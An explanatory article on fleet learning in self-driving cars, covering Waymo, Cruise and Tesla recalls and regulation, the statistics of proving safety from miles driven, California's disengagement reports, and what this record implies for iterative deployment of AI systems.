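# Fleet learning in self-driving cars as a precedent for making AI safe through deployment

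## What fleet learning is and what it is said to show about AI

Fleet learning is the practice of using data and failures from many cars that run the same software to improve that software in all of them. The American companies Waymo, Cruise and Tesla have relied on it to develop self-driving cars, with different results. People also cite their record in arguments about artificial intelligence in general. The companies put imperfect cars on public roads, the cars failed, engineers corrected them, and at least one company's cars now crash less often than human drivers do. Some AI developers expect the systems they release to the public to improve in the same way.

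### The learning loop

One turn of the loop has five steps:

1. A failure occurs. A car hits something, blocks a fire engine or drives where it should not.
2. Somebody notices, whether from the car's own sensor records, a passenger's complaint or a police report.
3. Engineers find the cause.
4. They write a correction and test it.
5. The company sends the correction to every car.

Waymo went through these steps in the autumn of 2026. One of its driverless taxis was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo then changed how its software responds to police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It completed the update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

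A human driver who misread the same officer would probably learn from it too, but the next driver to reach the intersection would know nothing about it. People pass on what they learn about driving through instruction, law and road design, but this takes years, and nobody can copy one driver's experience into another.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave this contrast its best-known wording in October 2015, when Tesla released Autopilot, its software for automatic steering and lane changes. He told reporters, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*). Musk called the method "fleet learning technology", and the motoring magazine Evo explained that a Tesla parked in a garage gains as much from the data as one on the motorway.

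Musk's sentence is misleading if taken literally, because Tesla does the learning, at its own pace, using examples from the cars. In the process Fehrenbacher described, a car records what its sensors and its driver do and sends the data to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla uses the data to train its algorithms, tests the result and puts it into a later software release.

Some early owners thought they could see fleet learning happening. *Tesla's Self-Driving Car Gets Smarter* (Nextgov, 2015) quotes one who had driven a little over 300 miles on Autopilot, mostly commuting. On the first day the car veered toward each exit ramp, and the owner had to force it to stay on the interstate. Within days it only hesitated slightly. This is one person's impression of one commute, and software updates are unlikely to explain day-to-day improvement because Tesla tests its software before releasing it. Tesla was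 also building detailed maps from its customers' driving, and newer map data might explain the change better, but the owner had no way of telling.

The loop can break at any step. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may draw no complaint, so the loop never starts. Engineers may correct the wrong cause, and the failure then comes back. The last step sends the correction to every car, even if the correction is bad.

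### Who is driving, and where

The word "self-driving" covers two kinds of system, and the difference affects how much a company can learn from each. Driver assistance is software that steers and brakes while a human must watch and be ready to take over. An automated driving system does all the driving, under stated conditions, with no human supervising. On the scale of automation that the engineering body SAE International maintains, driver assistance of this kind is Level 2 and a robotaxi is Level 4. (At Level 3 a human sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request. Level 5, which would mean driving anywhere in any conditions, does not exist yet.)

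With driver assistance, the person in the seat is both a safeguard and a source of risk. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives two reasons for the risk: supervising a machine is monotonous, so attention fades, and many drivers trust the software too much. The human also makes failures harder to count. When the owner in the exit-ramp story pulled the wheel back, no crash occurred and nobody filed a report, so Tesla had only a tug on the steering to interpret. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to catch its errors, so more of its failures are visible.

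An automated driving system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and places for which the company designed it and in which it has permission to drive. The domain can change from hour to hour. A Waymo engineer told Baron (*In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*) that in heavy rain a car might take surface streets instead of the freeway. The domain can also shrink after a failure. When Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, the company had no software fix ready and took its cars off freeways. That protects road workers in the meantime, but the software is no better at recognising a closed lane. Fewer failures can therefore mean that a system has improved, or only that it now drives in fewer places.

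A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat may still rely on people. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff, who respond from a distance when a car meets a situation it cannot interpret. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) notes that this assistance is not always enough when something changes abruptly on a fast road.

### Updates, recalls and regulators

Companies send corrections by over-the-air update, so the car downloads new software wirelessly and doesn't have to go to a workshop. If the correction concerns a safety defect, US law also requires a recall. A software recall is a filing with the federal road-safety regulator whose remedy is a software update. The cars may stay on the road throughout, and the company can file after the repair is done. Waymo filed its recall over hand-directed traffic on 19 November 2026, thirteen days after it had finished the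 update.

That federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it does not approve new cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with the standards, whereas most other countries require approval before launch, as The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) explains. Most of NHTSA's power therefore applies after release. When it doubts that a recall's remedy worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query. In November 2026 it opened one into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars that may still be passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

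Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and IIHS points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate without that figure. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies do not.

In California, where much of this history takes place, two state agencies have powers that NHTSA lacks. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or operate driverless cars on the state's roads, and it can withdraw or narrow that permission. In November 2026 it narrowed Waymo's permission, calling the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barring it from freeways until it could show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely, according to the Los Angeles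 Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the carrying of passengers and collects data on trips. Cities have almost no say, and Dave Cortese, a state senator from Santa Clara County, complained to Baron that Waymo was expanding "with as little local control as possible".

### Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It runs a robotaxi service with nobody in the driver's seat, which it opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then extended city by city. By Waymo's own count, its cars had covered 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, by the end of June 2026. In September 2026 it was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis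 by end of 2027*). A large part of these were in California, where Public Utilities Commission data showed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing the news site Semafor).

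Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and was for a time Waymo's main rival. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just struck, and California suspended its licence. More than a year later, Fortune (2024) described Cruise as still trying to recover, and that same month General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise never published its mileage as Waymo does, so its safety is hard to judge, but crash reports give a rough idea of its size. In reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo cars that were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police.

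Unlike either of them, Tesla sells its cars to the public, and most of its fleet learning has drawn on customers' driving. The software in those cars assists a human driver. Even the package sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was Level 2 in early 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *Tesla Autopilot*, which means a human has to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road. Tesla now also runs its own robotaxis. Some are ordinary Model Y cars, a portion of which carry a human safety monitor, and others are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals that began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla robotaxis in the Texas state register on 11 November, five more than Waymo had there. But a registered car is not necessarily in service, and the register does not show which cars carry a monitor.

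### From cars to AI

The idea that using a technology makes it safe is about as old as Autopilot. At the 2015 launch, Musk said that the system would improve as drivers used it and that regulators would approve autonomous cars once the data showed they were safer. Fortune (2015) reported his estimate that full autonomy might be three years away. In 2016 he wrote that partial autonomy, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, so it would be morally wrong to hold it back for fear of bad press. He expected worldwide approval to require about 6 billion miles of driving, which would have taken five and a half years at the fleet's rate at the time.

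Waymo's executives have been more guarded, but they also ask the public to judge an imperfect technology against human drivers. In 2025, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called driverless taxis "not perfection" but said they were safer than human drivers. Baron reported that she also believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety.

The general claim behind these statements, deployment-driven safety, is that a technology becomes safe mainly because people use it widely and its makers correct it as it fails. Proponents argue that companies released cars that could not yet handle everything they would meet, the cars failed in ways that testing had not revealed, engineers corrected the shared software, and the cars became safer than human drivers. An AI system that millions of people use also produces failures that its developer can study and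 correct, so they say it too can become safe through release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues this way and uses the term iterative deployment for releasing models in steps, learning from how people use them and correcting the next version.

Much depends on whether the cars became safe mainly by learning after release. Waymo's project was eleven years old before the public could hail a driverless car, and the service then covered only one city. Waymo also says that its software goes through a formal safety review before it drives on public roads. If most of the safety came from that preparation, or from keeping the cars to roads they could manage, the record supports patience before release at least as much as learning after it.

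The claim that the cars became safer than people also rests on data from one company. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It could not make the same calculation for Cruise or any other company in its data because none of them had published their mileage.

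Even a sound safety record for self-driving cars would be evidence about other AI systems only to the extent that those systems resemble cars. A company can narrow its robotaxis' operating domain overnight, and it has a legal duty to report their crashes. A general-purpose chatbot takes questions on almost any subject, and a user who acts on a wrong answer may never discover the error, let alone report it to the developer.

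## How much a count of miles can prove

Fatal crashes are rare, so a self-driving car can go a long way without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering ten million miles without a death. Ten million miles without a death is therefore very little evidence of how often a self-driving fleet will kill someone.

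### The rule of three

When a car has driven T miles without a fatal crash, statisticians can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/T on its rate of fatal crashes per mile. To see why, suppose the car has a small, constant chance r of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − r, and its chance of getting through T miles is (1 − r)^T, which is very nearly e^(−rT) when r is small. This chance falls as r rises, and it reaches 5% when e^(−rT) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rT ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/T. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of T miles would happen less than one time in twenty.

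In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show, by this standard, that they match the human death rate. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so they require less driving, with 3.9 million miles needed without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

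The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. After two deaths, it needs about 580 million. Even Waymo's 271 million driverless miles fall just short of the minimum.

### Showing that a car is better than a person

A fleet that passed this test would have shown only that its cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence, and about 11 billion to have an 80% chance. The 100-car test fleet would need 518 years to drive 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215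 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock called "almost ludicrous".

Chance can hide a real difference in safety when the miles are too few. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the better fleet about 99. Chance alone typically moves a count of 99 by about 10, its square root, so a gap of 25 stands out. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts are 3.0 and 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. The gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation grows only with their square root, so detecting a difference in death rates half as large takes roughly four times as many miles.

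The same arithmetic makes large differences fairly easy to detect, especially in events more common than deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance will not explain a gap that large, although a poorly chosen benchmark could explain some of it. The result also provides little evidence about deaths alone, because it combines them with serious injuries.

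### Whether old miles still count

RAND's calculation treats all of a fleet's miles as tests of the same car. Philip Koopman called the study dated, partly for this reason, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. Every change in the roads and traffic around the car may invalidate its earlier experience, and so may every software update, which may come weekly. Updates meant to make the car safer therefore weaken the statistical evidence that it is safe.

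Insurers have the same problem. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a new risk that an insurer has to price. Using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, Jang estimated how far an insurer should rely on a city's own crash record, on a scale from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (use nothing else). The estimates for the four cities ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even with that many miles, more than half the weight in each city's estimate has to come from other data.

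Limited mileage can prove more when it is combined with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this, conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor begins with a few modest beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. Many probability distributions fit such loose beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer given the road results. This helps only if the starting beliefs are well supported. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the evidence for them would have to be very strong, and such evidence is harder to get for software built on machine learning. The paper suggests adding a simpler safety system that can prevent accidents by itself and that engineers can verify by conventional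 means.

Researchers have also used this method to plan staged releases, an approach called "confidence bootstrapping" that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises. A company limits its exposure at first, when it knows least, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. When conditions change, it may be able to reuse some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive the same roads in spring and summer. The earlier miles count to the extent that the assessor is confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous. This is a rigorous form of deployment-driven safety, but someone has to justify that confidence with evidence other than the miles.

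### What corrections add

So far this section has discussed how to measure the car's failure rate. Fleet learning is meant to lower that rate, and a short calculation gives a rough idea of how fast it can.

A fault is a flaw in the driving system, and a failure is an occasion when a fault causes trouble on the road. If a fault causes failures at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it has caused none after T miles is e^(−rT), by the reasoning behind the rule of three. If engineers remove every fault the first time it causes a failure, only the faults that have not yet caused one remain, so each fault contributes r·e^(−rT) to the failure rate on average. The sum of these contributions is the residual failure rate, the rate that remains after engineers have removed every fault found so far.

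The contribution r·e^(−rT) is small both for frequent faults, which have almost certainly appeared and been removed, and for very rare faults, which probably remain but rarely cause a failure. It is largest at r = 1/T, where its derivative, (1 − rT)·e^(−rT), is zero. A fault with this rate turns up about once in the distance driven so far and contributes 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. If the system started with N faults, its residual failure rate is therefore at most N/(eT).

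Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound for software in general in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996). For a fleet that starts with 100 faults, the bound is about 37 failures per million miles after 1 million miles, 3.7 after 10 million and 0.37 after 100 million. Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much driving. Lowering the bound to 1.09 per 100 million miles, the death rate for human driving, would take about 3.4 billion miles. That target is stricter than necessary, since many driving failures hurt nobody, but it shows roughly how much driving is involved.

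The real rate can be well below the bound, because all N faults would have to appear at exactly the same rate to reach it. If some faults are 100,000 times as frequent as others, Bishop and Bloomfield estimate that the bound overstates the failure rate by a factor of about four at most. They also checked the bound against an experiment on three versions of a program with 31 faults between them. Most of the observed times between failures were longer than the minimum the bound predicted.

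### Four assumptions

The bound holds only under certain conditions, which for a fleet of cars come to four:

1. Somebody notices every failure.
2. The first correction works.
3. Corrections add no new faults.
4. The operating domain stays the same.

If people notice only one failure in ten, the fleet has to drive ten times as far to reach the same bound. A kind of failure that nobody notices stays in the software no matter how far the cars drive.

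Wrong corrections have a similar effect. Bishop and Bloomfield found that if a fault has to cause several failures before engineers find the real cause, the bound on the failure rate rises in proportion. If each fault takes three failures to remove, the fleet with 100 faults may still have 110 failures per million miles after its first million, compared with 37 in the simple calculation. NHTSA's doubts about Waymo's school-bus update concern this problem.

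In the theory, a correction that introduces a new fault does little lasting harm to the bound. The new fault is subject to the same limit as an old one, except that its miles count only from the day it arrived. If a bad correction swaps one fault for another, the bound is almost back to normal once the fleet has driven much further. But a company that updates its cars constantly will always have made some corrections too recently for the fleet to have driven many miles since. The theory also assumes that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, whereas retraining a system to correct one failure can change how it behaves in unrelated situations.

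When a company expands where its cars drive, it partly restarts the count of miles. Bishop and Bloomfield divided a program's use into separate modes and treated each new mode as if nobody had tested the program in it. They expected the failure rate to jump whenever the program entered a new mode and to settle once it had spent long enough in all of them. A robotaxi company that keeps adding cities, or starts using freeways, should expect similar jumps. Its total mileage may be high even though its cars have driven very little on the new roads.

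### Very many rare faults

The bound also depends on N, and nobody has a good way to count it for a self-driving car. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from its length, but they have no similar way to estimate how many street scenes will confuse a trained neural network.

Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has argued that the number may be enormous. In his heavy-tail argument, most of the danger may come from situations that are each extremely rare but so numerous that the fleet keeps meeting new ones. In that case, even if engineers properly correct every failure they see, the failure rate hardly falls, because the next failure comes from a different situation that nobody has seen before.

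Two imaginary fleets show how much depends on N, the number of faults. Both start with 10 failures per million miles. One has 100 faults that each appear once in 10 million miles, and the other has a million faults that each appear once in 100 billion miles. In both fleets, engineers correct every fault perfectly the first time they see it.

| Miles driven | Failures per million miles, 100 faults | Failures per million miles, 1 million faults |
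| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| 100 million | under 0.001 | 9.99 |
| 1 billion | practically 0 | 9.9 |

In the fleet that began with a million faults, engineers have corrected only about 1,000 after 100 million miles. The formula N/(eT) still holds for this fleet but is useless, because it allows up to 3,700 failures per million miles and the fleet had only 10 to begin with. Bishop and Bloomfield noted the extreme case, in which software contains infinitely many infinitely small faults and testing and correction do not improve it at all.

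The two fleets are hard to tell apart during their first million miles, when each has about ten failures and no two of them are alike. Later, only one fleet's failure rate falls. A rate that keeps falling, on the same roads and with the same reporting, is therefore good evidence against the worst form of Koopman's argument. Both fleets would have a long list of corrected faults, so such a list is not good evidence against it.

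Conventional software seems to lie somewhere between these extremes. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cite data on IBM and Stratus operating systems in which fault frequencies varied very widely, with a few common faults and many rarer ones. Such software improves quickly while engineers remove the common faults, then more slowly. With a spread that wide, the bound on the failure rate is two or three times lower than N/(eT).

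Bishop and Bloomfield explain the pattern by noting that a program reaches a given piece of code only after a series of branches, and multiplying many probabilities together produces some very small ones. Road situations may work in a similar way. A car seldom meets a police officer directing traffic, and much more rarely meets one who is briefly hidden from it at the wrong moment. This is only an analogy, since they studied programs rather than roads, but it gives some reason to expect that rare faults will keep turning up for a long time.

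### RAND's case for early release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release, but this does not imply that developers should delay release. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting. They compared selling automated cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

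The researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about travel, adoption and improvement. In every scenario, early release saved more lives in the long run. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes their finding that early release also saved more lives in the short run in "nearly all conditions".

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios for general readers. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040 and account for 80% of driving after 30 years. These save 580,000 lives by 2070.

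These scenarios assume that the cars will improve. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model does not predict how fast the cars will get safer or how fast people will adopt them. Users supply both rates, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had taken over all driving in 2020 and never improved, they would prevent roughly 3,700 deaths a year at that level, or 185,000 over fifty years. Even allowing for some growth in travel, this is far less than the 580,000 deaths prevented that the model gives for waiting. The case for early release therefore assumes that the cars will keep improving after release, so it cannot be evidence that they will.

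RAND expected self-driving cars to improve because their software learns from experience, so more cars on more kinds of road should learn faster. In its model, waiting did about as well as early deployment only if the cars improved rapidly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Waymo has since come closer to this than they expected. Its driverless miles to June 2026 equal about 0.01 per cent of the miles Americans drive in a year, yet it already reports a very large reduction in serious crashes. That reduction applies to surface streets in a handful of metropolitan areas, whereas RAND modelled cars for the whole country.

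Kalra was more cautious than the model's results suggested. She warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome, and she thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the report, which was peer reviewed.

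Koopman objects to judging cars by total deaths alone. A fleet could reduce the total and still shift risk onto people who were safer before, such as pedestrians, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A company can also make its cars look better by comparing their driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous conditions.

A threshold of 10% is also impractical because nobody could check in advance whether the cars met it. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, showing that self-driving cars have a death rate 10% below the human one would take about 51 billion miles. American drivers together cover that distance in about a week, so a country that adopted the cars widely would soon learn whether they were 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, but only after they were in wide use. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling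 whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver.

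## California's disengagement reports

California published a much simpler measure of progress than the ones RAND considered. Between 2014 and 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's roads had to count their disengagements, the times the automated system was switched off because it failed or the safety driver took over. If engineers were correcting the software, this number should have fallen as the cars drove more miles. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, although the state's DMV warned against comparing them.

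### What companies had to report

The testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the notes to the California Code of Regulations' *Definitions*. The code's *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Switching the system off at the end of a shift didn't count. For cars without a driver, the definition covered deactivations required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

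Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, who or what had ended the automated driving, and the cause in plain language. It also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month.

Companies compiled their own figures for the reports. They did not have to report tests on private tracks, in other states or in simulation, or tests of systems below SAE Level 3 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, 2024).

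### The figures for Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

Each year in the table runs from December of the previous year through November. The rows for 2018 and 2019 combine annual figures from Automotive World with two-year totals compiled from the DMV's files in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021). Waymo's 2021 figures come from a Verge article copied on techyes.pages.dev, and Cruise's 2022 figures come from its report to the DMV for that year.

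| Company and year | Miles (approximate) | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, 2018 | 1.3 million | 114 | 11,000 |
| Waymo, 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,200 |
| Waymo, 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | 7,900 |
| Cruise, 2018 | 448,000 | 86 | 5,200 |
| Cruise, 2019 | 831,000 | 68 | 12,200 |
| Cruise, 2022 | 863,000 | 9 | 96,000 |

In 2020, Waymo reported only 21 disengagements, and Cruise claimed just one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles, according to The Robot Report.

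Waymo's disengagement rate then got worse in 2021, when the company was putting many more cars into San Francisco. Cruise's kept improving, and by 2022 it was more than five times as good as Waymo's. California suspended Cruise's licence less than a year after that reporting period ended.

Tesla barely appears in these reports. It held a testing permit, but according to The Robot Report, it did no autonomous testing on California's public roads in the 2017 reporting year. It was also missing from the 2021 figures. Its customers were using Level 2 driver assistance, so the state did not count their takeovers.

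### Same software, different numbers

Suppose two companies run identical software for 100,000 miles each. Each company's safety drivers become uneasy 100 times. In 10 of those cases the car is about to do something dangerous, and in the other 90 it would have driven safely without intervention.

Two hypothetical companies each test for 100,000 miles and meet 100 situations that make the driver doubt the car, 10 of them dangerous. Company A tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, so they take over 100 times, or once per 1,000 miles. Company B tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over in the 10 dangerous situations and 10 of the others, or once per 5,000 miles. Company B looks five times as good because it ran a riskier test, since a driver who waits may act too late.

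Company A could also review its takeovers afterwards, perhaps by simulating what the car would have done, and decide that safety had required only 10 of them. It would then report one disengagement per 10,000 miles and rank ahead of Company B. The legal definition allowed this because it depended on whether safe operation "requires" a takeover. A company that relaxes its instructions between years will also appear to have improved its software.

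Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, made a similar complaint in a January 2020 post, "The Disengagement Myth". According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he explained that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have managed. He compared it to sitting in the back of someone else's car and wanting to grab the wheel.

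Vogt also said the reports encouraged companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, and he had claimed in 2017 that a minute of testing there was worth about an hour in the suburbs. He had an interest in saying so, but Waymo's figures for 2021 are consistent with his point about location.

Some differences between companies were too large to take at face value. Lyft reported 38.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019, about 500 times Waymo's rate. Some of that gap may have been real, but Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, pointed out in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that different teams reported different things.

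Small counts also made the rankings unreliable. AutoX, a Chinese start-up, came first in 2021 with a single disengagement in about 50,100 miles. A blog post quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles observed that a second disengagement would have halved its score. Under the previous section's bound for a single event, 4.7/T, AutoX's true rate could have been as high as one disengagement per 10,700 miles.

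### The companies' changing view

The companies cited the reports when the numbers were good. Waymo (2017) cited that year's report as a sign of its progress, and two years later the company announced that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000. By early 2021, The Robot Report wrote that most companies in the field, including Waymo and Cruise, called the reports misleading, though Cruise was still publicising its own rate that same week.

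This inconsistency doesn't make the objections wrong. Vogt objected when Cruise's rate was close to the best in the state, so he was not just excusing a poor result. The DMV agreed with part of his case, saying in 2024 that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or for drawing broad conclusions about what the technology could do.

### After the driver leaves the car

The measure depends on having a safety driver to notice trouble. Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* explains that without one, a disengagement can only be a stop order from a remote operations centre or a failure that the software detects. If the software makes a mistake without detecting it, there may be no disengagement to report. Cruise reported no disengagements in its first 6,400 miles of driverless testing in California, but that result meant much less than it would have with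 a driver aboard.

In the 2023 reporting year, 3.27 million of the 9.07 million test miles were driverless. *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* (Juliussen, 2024) shows that companies reported few disengagements in driverless cars. Disengagement reports covered only driving under testing permits, so they no longer included a robotaxi service's miles once it moved to a deployment permit. Crash rates have since replaced disengagements as the main public measure of how safely driverless cars drive.

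### Fitting a learning curve

Despite its faults, the disengagement count was "the only standardized measure of this technology available to the public" in the United States, according to Claims Journal (2020). GM Authority (2020) reported that even Vogt thought the data was "really great for giving the public a sense of what's happening".

Disengagements are also far more common than deaths, so there are enough of them to analyse. Waymo reported 224 over about 2.7 million test miles in the 2018 and 2019 reporting years.

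Hong and colleagues used those two years to look for learning in four fleets, belonging to Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They assumed that a car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is

λ₀(t) × x(t)

where x(t) is the distance it drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's underlying rate per thousand miles. A falling λ₀(t) means that the same amount of driving produces fewer disengagements. They fitted three standard curves from software reliability to the data, then checked them against a flexible curve that could take almost any shape.

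| Company | Rate at start (per 1,000 miles) | Rate at end (per 1,000 miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| Cruise | 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Three of the four fleets improved. Pony AI's hundredfold gain is the least reliable of these results, because all the early events came from two cars that had driven very little.

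The researchers also tested whether some cars in a fleet disengaged more often than others after allowing for mileage, and found no sign that they did. Cars that share software would be expected to show this result, but the evidence is weak because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each over the two years and Cruise's averaged about half of one.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the data did not include driving speed, the test environment or the vehicle model. The data also did not include what companies told their safety drivers. A falling curve might therefore reflect better software, easier roads or more patient drivers, and the model cannot separate these causes.

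Waymo's fitted curve, extended to the middle of the 2021 reporting year, gives about 0.02 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Waymo reported 0.126, roughly six times as many and more than at any point on the curve during the two-year study. Hong and colleagues did not make this forecast, and curves of this kind often fail when extended. But the jump is what Bishop and Bloomfield's theory predicts when a system enters conditions it has little experience of.

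Other researchers have built on this approach. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) develops methods for planning road tests from disengagement data, treating the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalyses the California records and stresses that they count exits from autonomous mode, not crashes.

The mileage in the reports may be more useful than the disengagements. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used it to convert counts of self-driving incidents into rates per mile. For deepfake fraud, they had no record of software use, so they estimated it from the popularity of deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

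### What the log is worth inside a company

Most of these objections concern comparisons between companies or between years, which engineers don't need in order to find faults. A takeover marks a time and place where a trained observer thought something was going wrong, usually before anyone was hurt, and the company has the sensor recordings. Engineers can replay the scene, work out what the car would have done, group similar cases and run the next software version on all of them.

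A courtesy takeover is also useful, since it may show that the car was driving awkwardly. Company A in the example above has the worse public figure but the better log, which contains all 10 dangerous situations and 90 others to examine. If the state or the press rewards a low count, the company has a reason to collect less of the data its engineers need.

A company can also use the log to judge its safety drivers. Google said in its first report that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond when the software prompted them to take control, according to Automotive Fleet.

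### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules that ended disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's definition was narrower than that.

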